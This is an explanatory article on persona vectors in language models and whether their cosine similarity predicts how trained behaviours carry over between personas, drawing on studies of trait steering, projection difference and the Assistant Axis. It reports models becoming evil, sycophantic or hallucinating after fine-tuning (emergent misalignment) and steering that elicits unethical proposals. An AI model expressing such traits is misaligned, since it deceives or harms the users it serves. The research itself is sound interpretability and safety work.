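# Persona vectors and whether their cosine similarity predicts which behaviours carry over between personas

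## What a persona vector is and how two of them are compared

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The same model can write as a tutor, a pirate or a hostile stranger, and it can respond to a wrong answer with flattery or blunt correction. Researchers call such a pattern of behaviour a persona if it is consistent and can be described in a few words. A persona vector is a list of numbers that represents a persona inside the model. Researchers compute it from the model's internal state while the model is showing the persona's behaviour or preparing to show it.

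Carry-over happens when a behaviour that developers trained under one persona or prompt appears under another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which training rewarded creature metaphors under a prompt for a nerdy persona, and the chatbot then brought up goblins under other persona prompts, in conversations where they were irrelevant. A trained behaviour might carry over to personas whose vectors are close to the original persona's and not to those whose vectors are far from it. Whether distance between vectors predicts carry-over is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which vectors one compares and how.

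### Activations, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-4B, two open models used repeatedly in this research. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

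A model computes new activations for every text. Its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay fixed unless someone trains the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which the model learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. In post-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model's replies in a dialogue suit their preferences. The result is a chat model with a default persona, the assistant character it adopts unless prompted otherwise. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

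A system prompt is text placed before the user's message to instruct the model how to behave, such as "You are a helpful assistant". It changes the model's activations but not its weights, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. System prompts are usually used to elicit personas, but *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt from the persona itself, which is the tendency that runs through the responses, such as agreeing with the user or expressing uncertainty. A model fine-tuned on enough flattery may flatter without a system prompt, and a model prompted to be cruel may refuse.

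### Three kinds of vector under one name

The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction among such numbers predates chat models. In word2vec, a 2013 method that assigns vectors to words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Ten years later, work known as representation engineering extracted directions for qualities such as honesty from language models by contrasting prompts. Lambert (2026) traces this line of work up to persona vectors in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

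A trait vector is the direction for a disposition such as sycophancy. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out after Chen and colleagues (2025), starts from the name of the trait and a short description. A second language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, and the model under study answers questions under both. Researchers record the activations at a chosen layer, average them over the tokens of each response, and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

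v = (mean of a over responses that show the trait) − (mean of a over responses that do not)

Here a is the average activation of one response. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) ask each of 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 responses per persona. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only responses above a threshold on both scores are included in the means. Without this filter, responses in which the model did not follow its instruction would bring the two means closer together.

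A difference of means could reflect anything that separates the two groups of responses, such as length. Researchers therefore test a trait vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model generates text.

h ← h + αv

The trait should become stronger in the output when α is positive and weaker when α is negative. If both happen, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour and is not just a by-product of it.

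A role vector is the mean activation while the model plays a named character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, drew up 275 roles, among them gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each, and put the same 240 questions under every prompt, which makes 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues kept full and partial role-play apart, so that one role can yield two vectors, and dropped any set with fewer than ten responses. The vector is the mean over all response tokens, as a rule at the middle layer:

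r(p) = mean of a over responses in which the model plays p

The vector for the default persona is computed from the same questions, asked with either no system prompt or one that tells the model to respond as itself.

For a context vector, researchers take the measurement earlier, before the model has written a word. Zhao and colleagues put a system prompt s in front of 10,000 web texts and average the activation at the final token of the input:

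μ(s) = (1/N) Σ h(s, xᵢ), with N = 10,000

They do this separately at each of nine middle layers, and compare two prompts by averaging the result over the nine.

Papers use "persona vector" for trait, role and context vectors. Lu and colleagues use it for both role and trait vectors, and Zhao and colleagues use it for context vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models and that recent work uses the word interchangeably with trait, role and character. But the three kinds of vector are not interchangeable. A trait vector is the difference between two averages, so it has a direction but no location, while role and context vectors are locations. A context vector reflects what the prompt sets up, regardless of how the model responds. If a model refuses to play a pirate when prompted to, it still has a context vector for that prompt,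 but its refusals would not contribute to a role vector for the pirate.

### Cosine similarity, projection and the part that all personas share

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Chance produces very little similarity in spaces this large. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time.

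A cosine that looks low can therefore still indicate a meaningful similarity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate states. The earliest vectors they could obtain had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding vectors from early in pre-training to the finished chat model still shifted its behaviour towards the trait.

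Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so doubling an activation leaves its cosine with every direction unchanged. The projection of an activation a onto a vector v, (a · v) / ‖v‖, is the distance that a extends along v, so it doubles when a does. When fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, the cosine between the shift and a trait vector measures how closely their directions match, and the projection of the shift onto the trait vector measures how far the activations moved in the direction of the trait.

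Both quantities depend on the layer, the token position and the texts used in the average. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared each trait's vector with itself across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found sharp shifts between some of them. Averages over responses to 1,000 everyday questions did not shift at the same layers, so the shifts seem specific to the personas rather than part of the general progress of the computation. Two studies that use different layers can therefore report different cosines for the same pair of traits. Token position matters because an average over a whole response reflects its content and wording, while an activation at the end of the prompt comes before the response. The texts matter because some give characters more occasion to differ than others. Lu and colleagues chose questions that invite different characters to answer differently, such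 as how one views people who take credit for others' work, rather than random web pages.

A less visible difficulty is that activations have a great deal in common whatever the text. They do not scatter evenly around zero; they sit off to one side of it, all in roughly the same direction. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation as

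x = αf + b + noise

where f is the feature of interest and b an offset present in every activation. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise and leaves αf + b. Their remedy, mean-centring, is to estimate b from the average over a broad sample of text and subtract it. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, they averaged activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and looked up which words each average pointed to. Before centring, all three pointed to the same five words, among them "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After it, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", the science-fiction vector to "interstellar", the sports vector to "victorious".

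Jorgensen and colleagues found that the offset was large in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and much smaller in the Llama-2 models, and that it grew over the first few layers in the larger GPT-2 models. A cosine of 0.95 between two averages can therefore be unremarkable in one model and informative in another. The offset should largely cancel in a trait vector, because both means contain it, but it stays in role and context vectors. Zhao and colleagues average over the same web texts under every prompt, so their vectors also share the contribution of those texts, and the cosines are very high. They report a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.0221 between the context vector for "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and the one for no system prompt. The cosine is therefore 0.978, even though the two contexts call for quite different behaviour.

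A raw cosine is the cosine of two vectors as measured, with whatever they share left in. A centred cosine is the cosine after the average over all personas in the set has been subtracted from each. An example with three numbers in place of thousands shows how far the two can diverge. Let three personas have the vectors

A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1), C = (10, −1, −1).

The first number in each vector, 10, is the shared offset, and the smaller numbers distinguish the personas. The inner product of A and B is 100 and each has length √101, so their raw cosine is 100/101, or 0.990. For A and C it is 99/√(101 × 102), or 0.975. All three personas look nearly identical on this measure. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The cosine is then 0 for A and B, which now look unrelated, and −0.707 for A and C, which now look opposed.

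Centring also makes each cosine depend on which other personas are in the set. Without C, the mean of A and B is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and the centred vectors are (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). These point in exactly opposite directions, so the centred cosine of A and B falls from 0 to −1 although neither persona has changed. Because centred vectors always sum to zero, some of them must point away from others, so a negative centred cosine does not prove that two personas are opposites in an absolute sense.

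### Why similarity might forecast carry-over

The simplest reason to expect a link comes from the arithmetic of training. Take a single linear layer, which turns an input x into an output Wx, where W is its table of weights. A gradient step, the elementary move of training, changes the weights by a multiple of the error at the output times the input:

ΔW = −η e xᵀ

Here e says how the output ought to change and η sets the size of the step. The same changed weights now apply to every other input. For an input x′ the output changes by

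ΔW x′ = −η e (x · x′),

in proportion to the inner product of x and x′. After many steps the layer's total change is a sum of such terms, one for each training example, as *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) writes it out. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, describe such a layer as a memory that answers a new input by taking its inner product with every input it trained on, and they date the result to the 1960s.

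Suppose training happens under persona A. The inner product of A with itself is 101, with B it is 100 and with C it is 99, so 99% of the change made on A reaches B and 98% reaches C. Nearly all of this carry-over comes from the first number, which contributes 100 to each inner product. The centred vectors would instead predict no change on B and a full-size change in the opposite direction on C. Raw and centred vectors both place B closer to A than C, but the centred predictions of how much carries over are badly wrong, because subtracting the mean removed the part that carried the change. Mean-centring is good at isolating what is distinctive about a persona, but it can be a poor guide to transfer, which may depend on what the personas have in common.

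The inner product, unlike the cosine, also grows with the lengths of the vectors. Doubling B's length would double the change on B but leave the cosine between A and B the same.

This is only an illustration, and real networks differ from it in several ways. In a deep network, the earlier layers also train, so the inputs A, B and C change during training, and the percentages computed at the start may not hold at the end. The layers in between are not linear. Fine-tuning also acts on every token of a response, while a context vector describes one position before the response begins. Finally, a change of a given size in a layer's output may change the choice of words under one persona but not under another.

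A model can still learn to keep personas apart when their raw cosine is near 1, if the training data require it. In the example, a unit with the weights (1/30, 2/3, −1/3) responds with 1 to A and with 0 to both B and C. Training on A alone would never reach these weights from zero, since every step adds another multiple of A, but training that also requires the behaviour to be absent under B and C could. The 99% therefore applies when the data contain no such requirement.

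Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer a psychological version of the same expectation. In their persona selection model, published in February 2026, they propose that pre-training produces a language model able to simulate many characters, drawn from real people, fiction and depictions of AI, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For an input x and an output y, one asks "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the pair makes the Assistant more like that character.

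They apply this to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. A language model that learns to write insecure code goes on to express a wish to harm people, and they propose that this happens because a person who plants security holes is more likely than others to have such wishes. This explanation also depends on similarity, but on similarity of character as a reader would judge it. They state their model without using angles between vectors.

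The two expectations can differ. Marks and colleagues give the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the insecure code as training data but add a request for insecure code to the prompt. The code then reflects obedience instead of malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not follow. The added request changes the input only slightly, and judging by the distances that Zhao and colleagues measured between quite different system prompts, the raw cosine between the contexts with and without it is probably close to 1. The one-layer argument would then predict almost the same spread in both cases, whereas the persona selection model predicts a large difference, as the experiments found.

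Evidence that models reuse the same internal representations for different characters connects the psychological account to the vectors. Marks and colleagues cite work on features, the components into which researchers decompose activations. Injecting features that are active when people in pre-training texts are sycophantic or sarcastic makes the Assistant behave the same way. If characters share such components, changing one component could affect several characters at once. But the persona selection model predicts how training changes the Assistant, and doesn't establish whether a pirate played by the same model should change too. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. Reused representations may just be the ones easiest to interpret with current methods, they note, which would bias the evidence towards their account.

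### Four comparisons and what each could forecast

Studies that report a cosine between "persona vectors" may be making any of four comparisons.

Researchers can also compare a trait vector with the change that fine-tuning causes in a model's activations. They record activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, subtract, and project the difference onto the direction for a trait such as sycophancy. A large projection suggests that the trained model will be more sycophantic. Lambert describes a variant used before training, which measures how far a training example's activations diverge from the model's own along the trait direction and flags examples likely to shift the trait. This comparison concerns which traits a model acquires, and it needs no second persona. However, part of the change may be a non-specific shift that, like the offset in the example above, is present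 in every such difference, whatever trait the training targeted.

The cosine between two trait vectors could predict spillover, where training or prompting a model for one trait also changes another. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of vectors for the poles of the Big Five personality dimensions, reports a cosine of 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. Lambert describes the similarities between different dimensions as small, but all three of these pairs cross dimensions. When steering, a push of length 1 along the calm vector also moves the activation 0.751 along the dependable vector. It is a conjecture that the cosine predicts spillover from training, because fine-tuning a model on calm responses may also move it in directions other than the calm vector. *PERSONA* attributes the high cosines to stereotypes in the training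 corpus, which the model may or may not act out.

Comparisons between two role vectors or two context vectors are the most relevant to carry-over. Each vector represents a character or a prompt, and the prediction is that the more similar two vectors are, the more a behaviour trained under one character or prompt will appear under the other. The choice between raw and centred cosine matters most here, because these vectors are locations that still include the offset they all share. A common special case measures how far a character or a prompt is from the default persona.

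The remaining comparison holds the trait fixed and varies the persona. Researchers extract the vector for assertiveness from the default persona, extract it again while the model plays another character, and compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vectors differ, and that the differences go along with differences in how well steering and monitoring work. If the cosine is low, a trait vector from the default persona may measure the same trait inaccurately in another character, and a study that relies on it could miss carry-over that happened or report carry-over that didn't.

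Whichever comparison a study makes, it usually reports the correlation between the similarities and the measured behaviour. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values fall on a straight line, from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks instead of values, so it is 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, even if not in a straight line. Zhao and colleagues, for example, find with both measures that behaviour stays more confined the further its training context lies from the default persona. They measure confinement as narrowness, which is the rate of a trained behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If a behaviour appears in 60% of responses under the training prompt and an average of 50% under other prompts, its narrowness is 10 percentage points.

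A high correlation supports a claim about which personas receive more of a change, but it is little evidence of how much each one receives. In the three-number example, similarity ranks B and C correctly, and a set of such personas could yield a perfect Spearman correlation, but a developer who wanted to keep the behaviour out of C would still find 98% of it there.

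## Trait vectors and forecasting personality change from training data

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways its developers did not intend. Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey showed in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that trait vectors can detect these changes after training and often forecast them beforehand. They worked mainly with three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), also mentions experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

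### From a description to a vector

In the standard procedure for trait vectors, a second language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. *PERSONA*, which reuses this procedure, gives its materials for the trait "consistent". One prompt tells the model to prefer traditional, established methods, and its opposite tells it to prefer novel ones. A typical question asks how a company should approach updating its business strategy. The rubric lets the judge model mark an answer as a refusal instead of scoring it.

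Chen and colleagues use half the questions to generate responses for the vector and the other half to test it. They keep only responses to eliciting prompts that score above 50 for the trait and responses to suppressing prompts that score below 50. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives one candidate vector per layer. They then steer the model with each candidate and choose the layer where steering changes the trait most.

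The effect of a trait vector depends heavily on the layer where it is added. *PERSONA* added each of its ten Big Five vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five different layers. Averaged over the ten traits, the trait score was 71.4 at layer 20, but 56.9 at layer 15 and 56.7 at layer 25. The gap was larger for carelessness, which scored 84.4 at layer 20, 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. A researcher who tested only layer 15 or 25 could therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no direction for carelessness.

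The choice of models to write the prompts and judge the responses seems to matter less. When *PERSONA* replaced the commercial model that wrote the prompts with a very small open one, the steered model's score on a personality benchmark fell from 9.60 to 8.93 out of 10. Three human experts rated 200 responses, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the judge model's.

The procedure fails when a model won't produce the trait at all. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b refused to give examples of evil behaviour whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no positive examples to average. They got a working vector only from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous.

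### What steering changes

Steering with a trait vector made the two models of Chen and colleagues propose unethical acts, flatter the user or invent information, depending on the vector. The size of the effect varies widely between traits. These are some of the scores that *PERSONA* reports for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it adds different multiples of a trait's vector:

| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
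|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The model is already so dependable that the vector adds nothing. Self-interest hardly responds to steering, which *PERSONA* attributes to safety training. Zeng and colleagues find the same split on a larger scale. Their nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were all strong in both models before steering and barely changed with it. Hyperbole and sycophancy were among the traits that changed most. Moving a model the same distance along two trait vectors can therefore change its behaviour by very different amounts, which any forecast based on distance alone will miss.

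Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same length for comparison, so some of the gains they report could come from any disturbance to the model. That is a poor explanation, though, for a vector that produces its own trait and has the opposite effect when subtracted.

### Reading a trait before the reply

A trait vector can also help predict how strongly a model's next reply will express the trait. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it and combined them with different questions. They projected the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, onto the trait vector. This projection had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with the reply's trait score.

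The vector came from averages over whole responses, so it is a little surprising that it works at a single token before the response. Chen and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but they suspect that a persona is a hidden state that persists over many tokens, so a model's activations will be similar whether it has just shown a trait or is about to.

Most of the correlation came from differences between the system prompts, and it was more modest among replies under similar prompts. The projection easily separates a prompt that demands flattery from one that forbids it, but it is less reliable for predicting which of two ordinary conversations will end in flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning data may well resemble the second case.

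### The shift that fine-tuning leaves behind

To study the effects of training, Chen and colleagues built two kinds of dataset. One kind contained responses that openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and the other contained errors in a narrow field, such as wrong medical advice or faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Each dataset had a normal version and two versions of increasing severity. Training on the faulty mathematics made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate, which is an example of emergent misalignment.

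For each trained model they measured the shift along a trait vector at the last prompt token:

shift = (mean of h after training − mean of h before training) · v̂

Here h is the activation at that token and v̂ is the trait vector divided by its length. Across the trained models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the models expressed that trait.

A high correlation would mean little if other traits' vectors predicted the trait equally well. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested how well the shift along one trait's vector predicts a different trait's expression. These correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. Because they are generally lower than the correlations for matching vectors, Chen and colleagues conclude that each vector carries information specific to its trait. But the two ranges overlap. The strongest mismatched vector, at 0.86, accounts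 for about 74% of the variance in a trait's score (0.86² = 0.74), while the weakest matching vector, at 0.76, accounts for 58%.

Chen and colleagues observed that evil, sycophancy, hallucination and, surprisingly, humour tended to rise together during training, while optimism tended to fall. They suggest this happens because the trait vectors overlap, so a shift along one is partly a shift along another, and because the training data mix traits. For example, a response with a confident false claim may be both a hallucination and bad advice.

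The design of the datasets probably adds to the effect. If the severe version of every dataset makes a model worse in several respects at once, severity alone will produce a correlation between any two of those respects. A stricter test of specificity would compare datasets that are equally harmful overall but teach different traits. Without that test, the gap between the two ranges is good evidence of some specificity, but it does not show how much of a given shift is specific to the trait.

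### Projection difference, a forecast from the data

The shift is only available once someone has trained the model. To forecast a dataset's effect in advance, Chen and colleagues compare the responses in the data with the responses the untrained model would have given to the same prompts. The projection difference of a dataset D is

ΔP = (1/|D|) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v̂

In this formula, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the response in the dataset, and yᵢ′ is the model's own response. The function a gives the untrained model's activation at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the response.

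In an example with two numbers per activation, the sycophancy vector is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dataset has two prompts.

- On the first, the dataset's response has the activation (7, 6) and the model's own has (4, 2). Their projections are 9.0 and 4.0, a difference of 5.0.
- On the second, the activations are (5, 1) and (4, 3). The projections are 3.8 and 4.8, a difference of −1.0.

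The projection difference is the average, 2.0, so the dataset should make the model more sycophantic. All of the increase should come from the first example, because the second should slightly reduce sycophancy. A developer could drop the first example and keep the second.

Dividing by the vector's length matters when comparing traits, because otherwise a trait with a long vector would seem to change more than one with a short vector. Using (3, 4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), for example, would make every number above five times as large. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which measures traits in simple economic games, takes the inner product without dividing by the vector's length.

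The projection difference compares the dataset's responses with the model's own because some prompts bring out a trait no matter who answers them. Suppose a second dataset consists of requests for wedding toasts. Its responses have the activation (10, 10), which projects to 14.0, more than twice the average of 6.4 in the first dataset. But the model's own toasts have the activation (10, 9), which projects to 13.2, so the projection difference is only 0.8. Training on these toasts would teach the model little that it does not already do. The subtraction also removes the offset that all activations share.

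This is consistent with how gradient descent works. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the error at the output, so training changes the model little where its responses already match the data. The projection difference estimates how much of the change needed to match the data lies along the trait vector.

In the experiments, datasets with a larger projection difference produced models that expressed the trait more strongly. Chen and colleagues also tested the forecast on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each trait, they trained one model on the samples with the highest projection difference, one on the samples with the lowest, and one on a random set. Models trained on the high samples expressed the trait more than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low samples typically expressed it less. This is stronger evidence than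 a correlation over finished datasets, because the researchers used projection difference to select the data before training.

The pattern persisted after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Anthropic gives examples that a human reader or the judge model might miss. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination. The method can therefore find samples that reading the data would not reliably catch, but it requires generating a response to every prompt.

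### Supplying the shift during training

The results so far do not establish whether the shift along a trait vector produces the new behaviour or only accompanies it. In preventative steering, which bears on this question, Chen and colleagues add a trait vector to the model's activations while it trains on data that would teach the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Models trained this way acquire much less of the trait than they otherwise would.

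Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, but the gradient step explains it more plainly. If fitting the data requires activations further along v, and the researchers add that shift themselves, little error remains in that direction, so training barely changes the weights along it. Once the researchers remove the vector, the model's trait is roughly where it began. If the shift were only a by-product of learning to flatter, adding it would not reduce the error, and the model would learn to flatter anyway.

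On this account, it should matter how much of the vector is added, since adding too little leaves part of the error in place. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses preventative steering as a baseline for another method, tried coefficients of 1 and 5 and got better results with 5.

Adding a large vector during training does not seem to disrupt learning in general, though the evidence here comes from one dataset and one trait. In a preliminary check, Chen and colleagues trained a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil vector at a strength that had fully prevented evil when the advice was faulty. Mistakes in medical answers fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector, so the model still learned from the data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 72.3, compared with 72.4 for the original model and 68.8 for the model trained without the vector. Subtracting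 the vector from a finished model also reduced the trait, but lowered the model's general ability somewhat.

### Adding vectors and the side effects of overlap

If trait vectors overlap, steering or training along one should affect others. *PERSONA* reports the most detailed figures. It describes its ten vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles) and treats them as components that can be added and subtracted. Opposite poles should point in opposite directions, and outgoing and solitary do, with a cosine of −0.843. But the high cosines between traits from different dimensions, such as calm and dependable, or nervous and careless (0.601), are hard to reconcile with approximate orthogonality.

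Other studies of the Big Five disagree about how much the trait vectors overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found several trait directions that were nearly orthogonal. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlaps, for instance between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all its vectors to be orthogonal made steering much weaker, which suggests that what the vectors share is sometimes part of how the model produces the trait. It therefore adjusts only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, a threshold that several of *PERSONA*'s pairs exceed. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement, since the first study averaged over questionnaire items and characters, while *PERSONA* contrasted prompts for single poles.

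Adding vectors worked well in the cases *PERSONA* tested. The inventive vector alone raised inventiveness from 63.3 to 88.4, and the nervous vector alone raised nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6. Together they produced scores of 87.9 and 44.8. Their side effects on carelessness also added up. The inventive vector alone raised it by 0.7 points and the nervous vector by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4, from 2.8 to 11.2. But this is an easy case, because the inventive vector overlaps little with the nervous and careless vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which addition succeeded when the vectors were approximately orthogonal.

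Zeng and colleagues tested vector addition more widely, on all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at a strength of 2.5. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In another 67, one trait stayed strong while the other scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. In the remaining 40, both traits dropped by more than 20 points. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait by default.

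They sort the pairs by type of trait rather than by angle, though the angle could also matter. Two vectors of strength 2.5 at right angles have a combined strength of 3.5. The combined strength rises to 4.7 if their cosine is 0.75 and falls to 1.4 if it is −0.84. Closely aligned vectors might fail because their combined strength is too great for the model to stay coherent, and opposed vectors might fail because they cancel.

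None of these studies tests whether the side effect of steering grows in proportion to the cosine. Such a test would need many pairs of traits with different cosines and a measured side effect for each. *PERSONA* reports the cosine and the side effect for one pair, nervous and careless. Adding the nervous vector at twice its length raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. *PERSONA* takes this as a sign that steering mainly affects the intended trait even though the two vectors overlap.

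The same figures are evidence against using the cosine to predict the size of an effect. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding twice the nervous vector moves the activation 2 × 0.601, or about 1.2, lengths along the careless vector. That is further than adding the careless vector once, yet it raises the carelessness score to only 18.2, compared with 83.8 for the careless vector. Carelessness evidently depends on more than the position along the careless vector. The part of the nervous vector at right angles to the careless vector may reduce carelessness, which would make sense if nervous characters also tend to check their work.

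The careless and nervous vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, but they moved compliance with harmful requests in opposite directions. The unsteered model complied 25.3% of the time. The careless vector raised this to 29.1%, and the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. These differences are small and come from one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues pose as an open question whether correlations between trait vectors predict which traits appear together. The example in *PERSONA* suggests that the cosine may correctly predict the sign of a side effect but give a poor estimate of its size. Training could have different side effects, because the data, rather than a single vector, determine how the activations shift.

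### One persona at a time

All these forecasts concern how a dataset or a vector affects a trait, and none compares two personas. Suppose a developer trains a model to flatter while it plays a pirate. The projection difference can show that the data are sycophantic, and the shift along the sycophancy vector can confirm that the pirate now flatters. Neither measurement shows whether the same model would also flatter when playing a physician or a poet, because the calculations don't include those characters.

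Giving the trained model the physician's prompt and measuring the shift along the sycophancy vector would detect carry-over only after training. It would also assume that this vector, which comes from the default persona, still measures sycophancy in a physician. Forecasting carry-over before training requires a measure of how close the physician is to the pirate, and therefore a vector for each character.

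## The map of characters and their distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues computed their role vectors in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 275 characters could yield one vector for full role-play and one for partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Gemma produced enough responses for 448 of the 550 possible vectors, Qwen for 463 and Llama for 377.

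### Principal components of persona space

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Lu and colleagues first centre the role vectors by subtracting their mean. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction w of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) Σ (cᵢ · w)²

where cᵢ is the i-th centred vector and n is the number of vectors. This quantity is the variance along w. PC2 is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on.

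After centring, the three personas in the earlier example are A = (0, 1, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0, −1, −1). PC1 runs along (0, 1, 1) and accounts for 75% of the variance. A and B both project to 0.71 on it and C projects to −1.41, so PC1 separates C from the other two. PC2 runs along (0, 1, −1), accounts for the remaining 25% and separates A from B. A map that used only PC1 would put A and B at the same point.

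Four components explain 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions, although a different list of characters might need more. The persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from 18,777 chatbot replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

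### Where the Assistant sits

The first principal component (PC1) has evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. Each model has its own activation space, so the cosine between two models' PC1s would be meaningless. Lu and colleagues therefore took the cosine between each role's vector and PC1 within each model, then correlated these values across models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

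The other components are less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager, and the two models' versions correlate at 0.89. Gemma's PC2 runs from informal to systematic roles and correlates with the others at less than 0.61. PC3 differs even more between models.

Lu and colleagues then projected the default persona's mean activation onto the components. On a scale where the most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1, the default persona was extreme on PC1, at 0.03 from one end, but fairly ordinary on the next nine components, at between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

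Part of this result could come from the choice of vectors, because the model still calls itself an AI in some of them and not in others. That difference alone would create variation between Assistant-like and other answers. But Lu and colleagues found a similar first component among 240 trait vectors, which have no such division. It runs from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to ones like flippant, mercurial and bitter.

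They define the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference of means:

axis = (mean of a over default responses) − (mean of r(p) over fully played roles)

A response's projection onto the axis measures how Assistant-like it is. The definition guarantees that the default persona lies further towards the Assistant end than the average role, so the evidence that this distinction dominates comes from PC1. The axis and PC1 have a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over PC1 because PC1 can mean something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default persona was at neither end of PC1. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only direction for the Assistant.

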